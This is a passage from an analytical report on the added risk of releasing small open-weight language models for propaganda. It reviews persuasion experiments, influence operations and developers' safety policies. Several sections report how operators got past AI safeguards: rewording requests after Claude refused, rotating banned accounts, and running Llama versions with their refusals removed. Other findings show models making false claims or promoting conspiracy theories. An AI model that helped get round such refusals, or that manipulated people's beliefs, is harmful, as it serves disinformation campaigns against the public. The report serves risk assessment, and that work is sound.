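| Running cost per draft, MiniCPM5 | $0.01 | assumption |
| Usable drafts, small model | 10% or 50% | assumption |
| Usable drafts, MiniCPM5 | 80% | assumption |

The low figure for the small model is consistent with the incoherent samples in recent papers on models of about this size. The high figure allows for the Cornell result that about two-thirds of readers found articles from the 355-million-weight GPT-2 credible. The 80 percent for MiniCPM5 is a little below the 89 percent for GPT-3 in a propaganda experiment that Musser cites, where 16 of 18 generated articles made the intended point. Musser warns that a model may be less reliable at articles than at tweets, so all three figures could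 be too high.

Reviewing a draft takes ten minutes and costs $0.912 in wages. The cost of each usable article is then:

```
by hand:                     5.47 / 1                 =  $5.47
small model, 10% usable:     (0.912 + 0.001) / 0.10   =  $9.13
small model, 50% usable:     (0.912 + 0.001) / 0.50   =  $1.83
MiniCPM5, 80% usable:        (0.912 + 0.010) / 0.80   =  $1.15
```

If 10 percent of the small model's drafts are usable, it is worse than having no model, because the operator spends more time rejecting drafts than writing by hand would take. If 50 percent are usable, using the model takes a third as long as writing by hand, so an assessor who compared it with having no AI would find a serious risk. But it still takes more than 1.5 times as long as using MiniCPM5, which the operator can already download.

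The small model becomes the cheaper choice only when its usable share passes this level:

```
0.80 · (0.912 + 0.001) / (0.912 + 0.010)  ≈  0.79
```

The research model would have to be almost exactly as reliable as MiniCPM5. It costs a tenth as much to run, but this hardly helps because nearly all the money goes to paying the person who reads the drafts.

The result is the same if the operator can also use a closed model. Suppose the closed model produces usable articles 95 percent of the time at the same running cost as MiniCPM5, and regaining access after detection takes an hour and a quarter. The operator would prefer the closed model to MiniCPM5 as long as the chance of detection was below about 2.5 percent per draft. Above that, the operator would switch to MiniCPM5. The operator would not use the small model in either case.

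Other assumptions could make the small model more attractive. If the operator's laptop could not run MiniCPM5 and a better one cost $600, the extra 60 cents per article over 1,000 articles would lower the threshold from 79 to 52 percent. But the operator could instead rent time on a larger computer, which at an assumed 5 cents per draft would put the threshold at 76 percent. The operator could also use a smaller free model such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the university's model would have to beat those as well.

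If nobody reviews the drafts, the formula no longer includes wages, and the choice depends on running costs alone. The threshold falls to 8 percent, so the operator might choose the small model even if just 10 percent of its drafts are usable. But this would save about $2.50 over 1,000 usable articles, and the site would also publish 9,000 bad ones. That might suit someone who only wants to flood a search engine with text, but they could do the same with MiniCPM5 for a few dollars more. The fact that a propagandist chooses a model does not by itself mean that releasing it added much harm.

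If the university trained its model on a language that larger developers have neglected, releasing it could make fake news in that language cheaper. Suppose that only 30 percent of MiniCPM5's articles in that language are usable. The threshold then falls to about 30 percent. If half of the small model's articles are usable, it cuts the cost per article from $3.07 to $1.83, or about 40 percent.

These are the costs of producing text that one operator considers good enough to publish. They do not show whether the articles would change anyone's mind, which researchers have measured separately for models of different sizes.

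### How rarely developers make the comparison

Developers seldom publish even a simple comparison of this kind. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. The framework, published jointly by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, cites the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report for this claim, so the evidence is older than the framework.

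More direct evidence comes from Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They read the technical reports for the most downloaded family of open-weight language models released in 2025 by each of ten leading developers. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after someone had deliberately tampered with it, for example by fine-tuning it for harm. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. Without these tests, a comparison with a baseline may use the wrong figure for the new model, because people can alter open weights before misusing them. The tests alone do not provide that comparison. Casper and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

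A fuller comparison is possible. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biological and hacking tasks, then compared the results with those of other open and closed models. This takes a lot of work, and the right baseline is often uncertain. Zhang notes that a comparison of marginal risk can mislead if assessors use different baselines, and that agreeing on one is often difficult.

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for models near the frontier. For releases well below it, which include small research models, they recommend only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation. In the fake-news example, an evaluator could fine-tune both models for the task, generate 50 articles with each, and count how many an editor would publish. If the small model produced 5 usable articles and MiniCPM5 produced 40, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the usable share would be roughly 3 to 22 percent and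 66 to 90 percent. These intervals are too wide for estimating a budget, but they leave little doubt that the operator would choose MiniCPM5.

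## Experiments on whether smaller models persuade less

A post that a propagandist thinks good enough to publish may still change nobody's mind, so researchers test persuasion with survey experiments. They randomly split people into groups, show one group a persuasive text and another group nothing, and ask everyone how far they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. An effect of 6 points means that the text raised the average answer from, say, 50 to 56, not that 6 percent of people changed sides.

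These experiments test an assumption behind many impact statements, which is that a less able model is also less harmful.

### Single messages from 24 models

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models in a survey of 25,982 American adults. Twenty-two were open-weight models with 70 million to 72 billion weights. The other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were among the strongest closed models when the survey ran in April and May 2024. Their sizes were unpublished, so the researchers assumed 300 billion weights for each.

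To make the open models comparable, the researchers fine-tuned them all on the same 10,000 general instruction-following examples. Each model then wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten political issues, such as foreign aid and voting rights for convicted felons. Each participant read one message or none.

The average effect was 5.77 points for a model of average size, and it grew with the logarithm of the number of weights:

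```
extra effect = 1.26 · ln(larger size / smaller size)

twice the size:       1.26 · ln 2    ≈  0.9 points
ten times the size:   1.26 · ln 10   ≈  2.9 points
```

On the simple logarithmic curve, going from 7 to 70 billion weights adds as much persuasion as going from 0.7 to 7 billion. A log-logistic curve fitted the data modestly better and levels off sooner. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion weights would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, while the logarithmic curve predicts a difference of 2.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues had not planned the log-logistic analysis in advance.

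Direct comparisons between models also suggest that persuasiveness levels off at a small model size. Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, with 7 and 13 billion weights, were about as persuasive as the two closed models. No model was significantly more persuasive than a set of messages written by people.

However, "about as persuasive" is a fairly imprecise finding for any single small model. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the 14 models with up to 7 billion weights shared a quarter of the readers who saw machine-written text, which works out at about 350 readers per model. Assuming people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error when comparing one of these models with Claude 3 Opus is nearly 3 points either way, so Qwen1.5-7B could be 2 points less persuasive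 without the experiment detecting it. The overall curve is more reliable because it uses all 24 models.

### Where persuasion drops off

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models stopped persuading people somewhere below 7 billion weights, though they do not give an exact size. They found a likely reason by giving each message one point for mostly correct English, one for being on the assigned topic, and one for arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 points or less had no estimated effect on readers, and nearly all the persuasion came from models that averaged between 2.5 and 3. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, wrote incoherent, off-topic messages.

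Once the researchers adjusted for this score, a model's size no longer predicted how persuasive it was. Message length, emotional language and moral language did not predict it either. The researchers caution against reading too much into the score, which might just correlate with another quality they did not measure. But if the explanation is right, a small model's main disadvantage is that it produces more useless drafts, which means a lower usable share in Musser's cost formula.

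Nobody filtered the messages in this experiment. A propagandist using a small model could read every draft and discard the bad ones. The published text would then persuade about as well as a larger model's, but reviewing the drafts would take time. Model size would therefore affect how much work propaganda takes more than how strongly it persuades each reader.

The drop-off has probably moved to smaller sizes since 2024, because developers have trained small models on much more text. Many research models, such as Deschenaux and Gulcehre's, are probably still below it, because published samples from similar models are so incoherent. A researcher could check this by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, having it write 30 messages, and marking them on the same three questions. A low score on those questions would be better evidence that the model is harmless than a low score in maths.

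### Conversations

Model size seems to matter more when people talk to a chatbot and can argue back. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model did. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

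This study measured scale by the amount of computing used in training, which depends on both the number of weights and the amount of text. The researchers also varied the instructions they gave the models, what the models knew about each person, and how they had trained them:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computing | 1.59 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
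| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.26, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Among open models given the same general fine-tuning, each tenfold increase in training compute increased the shift in opinions by 1.83 points. Llama-3.1-8B shifted opinions by about 6 points and took about 100 times as much compute to train as the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, which has 500 million weights. Based on the fitted line, Qwen's effect would be an estimated 3.7 points smaller, less than half of Llama's. This suggests that models with fewer than a billion weights are considerably worse at live argument.

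Smaller models may persuade less in conversation partly because they tend to know fewer facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Among the strongest models, training made a larger difference than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also reports clear differences between developers, with Claude Sonnet 4 the most persuasive of four models and Grok 4 the least.

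Not every experiment has found an advantage for conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two teams agree that personalisation adds little, but the larger British study is stronger evidence on the effect of conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with elite debaters, including four world champions. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Without those limits, the models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters'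 54.

A small model can also write long replies quickly, so it may share part of that advantage, but the researchers didn't test one. For now, their results widen the known gap between the best closed models and small open ones in conversation, though there was hardly a gap for single messages.

### Training a small model to persuade

The table's result on picking replies is the most worrying one for small models. At each turn, the open model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw only the one that a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 56,283 earlier conversations, estimated would shift their opinion most. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o without reply selection.

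University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) refers to "very small, widely-available models" in describing the results. Llama-3.1-8B is small beside GPT-4o, but it has nearly 50 times as many weights as Deschenaux and Gulcehre's models. It also reached 9 points only with the help of a much larger closed model, which chose every reply after learning from tens of thousands of conversations with survey participants. Somebody could probably train an open model to choose the replies, but they would still need data on which replies change people's minds.

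Training the small model itself would be simpler, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. In the British study, fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations had no clear effect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 835 American participants, who read texts on ten political questions. A version fine-tuned on persuasive arguments shifted opinions 73 percent more than the version before that training. Texts by GPT-4 shifted opinions no more than neutral text did.

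The GPT-4 result is hard to believe because much larger experiments have found that models of its class persuade people. Dalmiere and colleagues' supplementary analysis also puts GPT-4 ahead of the neutral text at all three starting attitudes they examined, which doesn't fit their main finding. They did not register their plan in advance, and the data violated several assumptions of their main statistical test. The comparison between the two Llama versions is more believable than the one with GPT-4, but it needs repeating.

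*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a smaller model, with 3 billion weights, that learned by trial and error to persuade another language model. It became much more persuasive, but remained less persuasive than the frontier models. Because the listeners were language models, the result doesn't show whether the training would make the model more persuasive to people.

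There is very little evidence about models with fewer than a billion weights that were trained to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues mention a 2022 system for requesting charitable donations, which was built from models of at most 500 million weights and had a donation rate of 67 percent. They don't report how many people would have donated anyway, so the rate alone is weak evidence of persuasion. Still, a tiny model trained for one narrow task may do better at it than its general ability suggests.

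### Persuasion and accuracy

Persuasive models also made more false claims. In the British study, researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. Picking the most persuasive replies made the open models about 2 percentage points less accurate.

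The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones. Among the open models with the same fine-tuning, smaller ones were less accurate. A small model may therefore change fewer minds but leave the people it persuades with more false beliefs.

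A propagandist may want to persuade people of something false, and closed models can do that too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans talk to a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Several frontier models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. But instructing the models to use only accurate information sharply reduced their ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

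Someone who has downloaded the weights can often get around both measures. As closed models get better at refusing, the right baseline for this misuse becomes the best open-weight model rather than the best model overall.

### Two implications for a release

Suppose a university releases a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters and writes in its impact statement that the model is far less capable than Claude or GPT. That difference may hardly affect how well a single political message persuades readers. Compared with a world without AI, the model could do nearly as much harm per message as the best models, so the university can't argue that it is harmless because it is small.

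The same finding supports the other half of the university's argument. Anyone could already download Qwen1.5-7B when the message experiment ran in 2024, and it was about as persuasive as the closed models. In the formula for marginal risk, h_new and h_old are then almost equal, so people who switch to the new model do hardly any additional harm. A problem with many impact statements is that they cite a closed model as evidence of strength and an open one as evidence of access. Because the curve is flat, a statement about this misuse can cite one free model for both.

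If the university cites the flat curve to show that existing models are persuasive enough, it can't also cite its own model's low test scores to show that its model is safe. A researcher with a 170-million-weight model has an easier case to make, because such a model is probably too incoherent to persuade many people and better models are free.

The first implication is weaker for live conversation. An 8-billion-parameter model had a real effect in that setting, but the 2025 frontier models were more persuasive, with effects of roughly 9 to 12 points. A new small model would still have to be more persuasive than existing open models to add much risk.

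A model trained specifically to persuade is an exception. For someone who cannot use a closed model, the right comparison is with other open models. If the developer raised its model from 6 points to 9, it would need to show that another open model already reaches 9. Larger open-weight models may do so by now, but that needs testing. The program that picks replies, or the data used to train it, could matter more than the small model's weights, because other people could use either to improve any open model. The number of weights in the small model does not measure that risk.

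These experiments also used English speakers in Britain and the United States, so they do not show that free models are equally persuasive in languages with little training text.

### Why a survey effect is not the harm

Participants in a survey get paid to read the message or talk to the chatbot. A propagandist's audience has no such reason, and most of it will scroll past. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a post appears in front of 100,000 people, that 2 percent read it to the end, and that 40 percent of the effect lasts a month, about as much as in the conversation study:

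```
larger model:   100,000 · 0.02 · 6 · 0.4  =  4,800
small model:    100,000 · 0.02 · 3 · 0.4  =  2,400
```

These totals are average shifts of 0.048 and 0.024 points per person who saw the post. The larger model is twice as persuasive, but the operator of the small one could make up the difference by reaching twice as many readers. The operator of either model has to find readers through accounts, advertising or an existing following, because the model doesn't provide them.

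Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this gap between surveys and ordinary use. Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

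Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force people to have a long political argument. Kalla's experiment covered one policy, and the effect might be larger on a subject that people bring up more often. Kalla assigned people to use the chatbot, but the operator of a small downloaded model would first have to get people to talk to it.

Outside a survey, people also hear opposing views. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a short warning about a chatbot's bias against the participant's party cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28 percent. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse conspiracy beliefs that models had created. They also found that being talked into a conspiracy theory had little effect on the mock social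 media posts participants wrote. If real users behave the same way, the people a model persuades will spread fewer false beliefs to others.

Tadepalli (November 2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if these abilities carried over to the real world, their effects should be visible by now, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the models. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such effects. This is a reasonable argument against very large effects, but shifts of a point or two would be hard to see in an election, and covert operators do not publish their results. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also thinks the laboratory results probably do not carry over, but says it is surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive current models are.

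Limited attention is much less of an obstacle to one-to-one fraud, because the victim of a romance scam may willingly exchange messages for weeks. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had already made a difference to this kind of crime. The political experiments provide little evidence of how well a small model would do in such scams. A developer worried about them would need to test the model in long personal conversations and compare it with the open models that scammers can already download.

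## Which models influence operations have used

Investigators have identified the models behind several influence operations, and most of the operators did not use the strongest model they could get. This contradicts impact statements, which often assume that people with bad intentions will do so. The argument for releasing a small model can still hold, because it only requires that these people prefer some existing model to the new one.

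### DC Weekly and a commercial model

In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that DC Weekly, which looked like an American news site, belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its reporters did not exist. It took most of its articles from other outlets, probably to look genuine when it published invented stories about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

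Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They then started using a language model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day contained a note that it came from "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". Other leftover notes showed that the operators wanted a cynical tone towards NATO and the American government, and that they also used a model to score source articles for importance.

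The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights. The name GPT-3 comes from a note the model itself wrote, and language models often misstate their own version, so the operators may have used a successor. If the note is right, they chose a model that OpenAI had already surpassed with GPT-4.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues left out two slow months just before the change; including them would have made the increase look larger. They could not rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time.

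The topics changed too. The researchers used a classifier to score each article from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to concern a topic, and averaged the scores for a month before and a month after the switch:

| Topic | June 2023, copied articles | October 2023, rewritten articles |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

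Hamas's 7 October attack on Israel probably explains some of the rise in international news. Coverage of guns and crime still rose after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. A separate measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it captures how many topics each article mixes, not how many the site covers, so the new sources are better evidence of a wider range. The operators could use a model to add the slant, so they no longer had to find articles that already had it.

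For the reader survey, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and analysed answers from 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The model therefore seems to have increased the number of articles without making each one more persuasive. The comparison covers only the war in Ukraine, and its baseline is a demanding one, human-written propaganda that the site had stolen.

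DC Weekly mostly needed its model to rewrite and slant existing text, which is much easier than inventing a convincing story. A modest model can do this, and the site's successors appear to have switched to one.

### CopyCop and a downloaded Llama

Within months of the exposure, sites using the same methods appeared under the names of other American cities. Wack and colleagues cite earlier work on a network called CopyCop as evidence that these sites also used AI, so CopyCop is probably the same operation under new names. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, counts more than 300 sites the network set up between January and September 2025. The company names John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, as the very likely operator, with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

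According to Recorded Future, CopyCop now runs its own language model, probably one of two altered versions of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Other people had removed the refusals from both versions and published them for anyone to download.

There is fairly good evidence, beyond the company's own account, that the network runs its own model. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have both linked GRU money to Dougan's servers. Dougan also showed French television a script that calls Ollama, a free program for running downloaded models.

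Recorded Future inferred the exact model. Dougan had spoken of an "uncensored" Llama, and a leftover message in one article listed January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff. The company judged the closest match to be an 8-billion-weight Llama with data up to March 2023, and named the two most popular uncensored versions of that model. It acknowledges that models can misstate their cutoff dates, and popularity is only a hint about which version was used, so the 8-billion-weight size is plausible but not established.

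At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there was no very good model for amplifying Russian news, and called for training models without Western bias. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on. He may also have wanted to avoid bans, since OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but this is a guess.

The move may have lowered the quality of the network's articles. Recorded Future found published articles in which the model asked for clarification or struggled to produce the requested format, and suggests that removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. But DC Weekly had left similar text in its articles when it used OpenAI's model, so careless editing may be as responsible as the Llama model.

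If the inferred size is right, an operation with funding from military intelligence chose a model that fits on one good graphics card, even though much stronger models were free to download. This suggests that well-funded propagandists don't always use the best model. It is also consistent with Musser's calculation that a government would usually do better to download a model than to train one.

The size of CopyCop's audience is harder to establish. Recorded Future calls the operation's impact "significant" and says its targeted stories regularly get high engagement, but gives no overall figures. The company sells intelligence about such threats, so it has a commercial interest in that assessment. Its own findings suggest that few people read most of the sites. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's original stories or received any mention on social media. The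 other 29 republished rewritten news. The stories that did spread relied on deepfakes, forged documents and staged interviews, and on sympathetic influencers to promote them.

### Operators who stay with monitored services

Many operators still use closed models, even though the companies that run these models look for this kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, run by groups ranging from Russian state media to a French advertising agency. The cases it covers date from December 2025 to August 2026 and involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. None of the influence operations used the more capable Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic does not say why, but possible reasons include price, tighter safeguards, or operators being satisfied with the models they had.

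Some operators responded to bans by trying to get around them instead of switching to open models. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake news for rural viewers rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and private networks to get around a block on their country. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that tried to use ChatGPT again after a ban, and also used other companies' tools to make videos. These operators evidently found the effort of regaining access manageable.

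Operators sometimes responded to a refusal by rewording the request and continuing with the same plan. When Claude identified a document as political defamation, the sellers of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia negotiated milder wording and kept building. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

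These reports overstate how common closed models are among propagandists. Anthropic and OpenAI find misuse by examining their own services, so they would usually miss a campaign that runs entirely on a downloaded model. Both companies also have an interest in publishing cases that their safeguards caught.

### What governs the choice

Model quality matters most when operators want more than text. In Anthropic's cases, people used Claude to write software for managing fake accounts, build voter databases and draft plans for whole campaigns. The Malaysian platform handled about a thousand fake accounts and had data on all 222 parliamentary constituencies. A small research model could not do this work. An older model may be good enough for writing a short post or rewriting an article. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, reports that even GPT-3 wrote persuasive propaganda in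 an experiment with American readers.

Language requirements further limit which models an operation can use. The French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and the Bangladeshi operator needed simple Bengali. A small model trained on English web text would be useless for Bengali and for most of the agency's languages.

Cost seems to matter less than either, because operators can fill a website as cheaply by stealing articles as by using a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its site and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The operators used ChatGPT only for promotional posts, replies and logos.

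Some operators want to work without being monitored. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in October 2025 for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. According to the user's other reports, teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

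The user returned with the status report, which exposed the operation to the company that had refused to help with it. The user apparently chose convenience over caution, even though colleagues reportedly had local models. Monitoring is also a weak deterrent for routine work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that a meaningful share of the activity the company sees falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, that could equally come from an ordinary customer.

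Operators can use more than one model. If the Chinese user's reports are accurate, that user is a real example of the n_both group in the marginal-risk formula, because they used an open model alongside a closed one.

### How little reach depends on the model

In one Russian operation, a single ChatGPT prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. The same model wrote both tweets, so the difference almost certainly came from the accounts.

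The Chinese user's unit claimed to have made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3 percent) received over 300 shares or comments. Anthropic likewise found that most of the content drew little or no real engagement, and that state radio and television gave operators their widest reach. Anthropic can't see what happens to content after it goes live, so it relies on outside evidence for these judgements.

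In October 2026 OpenAI reported two campaigns that it rated 4 and 5 on a six-point impact scale, the first it had considered high-impact, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026). But people wrote some of the content. The Russian campaign hired people in Latin America to write much of what its fake research centre published, and they apparently did not know whom they worked for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.

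A campaign can reach people without influencing them. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

### No known case of a small research model

None of these reports describes a campaign that used a small research model. The nearest cases are CopyCop's use of Llama and the Chinese unit's claimed experiments. The Qwen2.5 model the unit tried may have been small, since versions start at half a billion weights and OpenAI does not say which size it was. But these are general-purpose models that large companies trained to follow instructions and promoted widely.

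The absence is weak evidence by itself, because outsiders can rarely tell which model someone runs on their own computer. Investigators learned about CopyCop's model from editing mistakes, an operator who talked, and government inquiries, and a more careful group would leave fewer traces.

A simple calculation shows how little the count proves. Suppose that one in five campaigns with local models used a small research model, and that investigators were equally likely to identify any of them. With only two known cases, the chance of finding no small research model would be:

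```
0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64
```

Investigators would therefore probably find no such use even if it were fairly common. The chance of finding none would fall below 5 percent only after they had examined 14 cases. The many campaigns that used ChatGPT or Claude don't count toward the 14, because those operators chose a closed model for at least part of their work.

The models that operators choose to run themselves are more informative. CopyCop apparently picked a popular model that followed instructions, worked with an easy installer and already had its refusals removed. Operators have many such models to choose from. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) draws on 8,608 online collections of open-weight models that people had altered to weaken their safeguards. With that selection available, an operator would have little reason to choose a 170-million-weight model that continues web text or one that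 solves only Sudoku puzzles. A research model of 8 billion weights that follows instructions and refuses nothing would be much closer to what operators look for, so its developer could not rely on the lack of known cases as evidence of low risk.

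## Company safety policies and the objections to judging by rivals' models

The companies that build the most capable models also compare them with what is already public, and some have written rules for doing so. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety policies, which set out when a model needs stronger safeguards before its developer can release it or train it further. The policies deal with extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts harm as severe only if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

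Propaganda rarely meets that standard. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory. No small research model comes near the abilities these policies cover. The policies still matter because the companies and their critics have examined the comparison with existing models far more closely than anyone has in an impact statement.

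In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the thirteen policies for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit. At least six companies referred to rivals' models, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models. Amazon considers whether a model gives material uplift beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search. Those tools may or may not include other companies' models.

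Meta's test is the most demanding. A model reaches its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. If two models could each help someone carry out the same attack, then on a literal reading neither would be critical, because the attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

### The current rules at three companies

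Anthropic has changed its position several times. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

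Anthropic dropped that clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company no longer promises to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It therefore separates the safeguards it plans to adopt on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry.

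Anthropic can still cite other companies' models as a reason to go ahead, but it must give more justification for doing so. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

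OpenAI's rule is more specific. According to the clause that Williams and colleagues quote, OpenAI can relax its safeguards in an area if it rigorously confirms that another developer has a model with the same dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

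The clause dates from April 2025 and may soon change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the critical level for hacking.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if a model reaches none of the danger thresholds, the company treats its risk as acceptable without comparing it with anything else. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, the company considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will be available, how often similar misuse has happened, and what other public models can do. When a similarly capable public model has few safeguards, the company considers the added risk from its own release likely to be low. The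 framework gives no weights for these factors, so outsiders cannot tell how much a rival's model would change the decision.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

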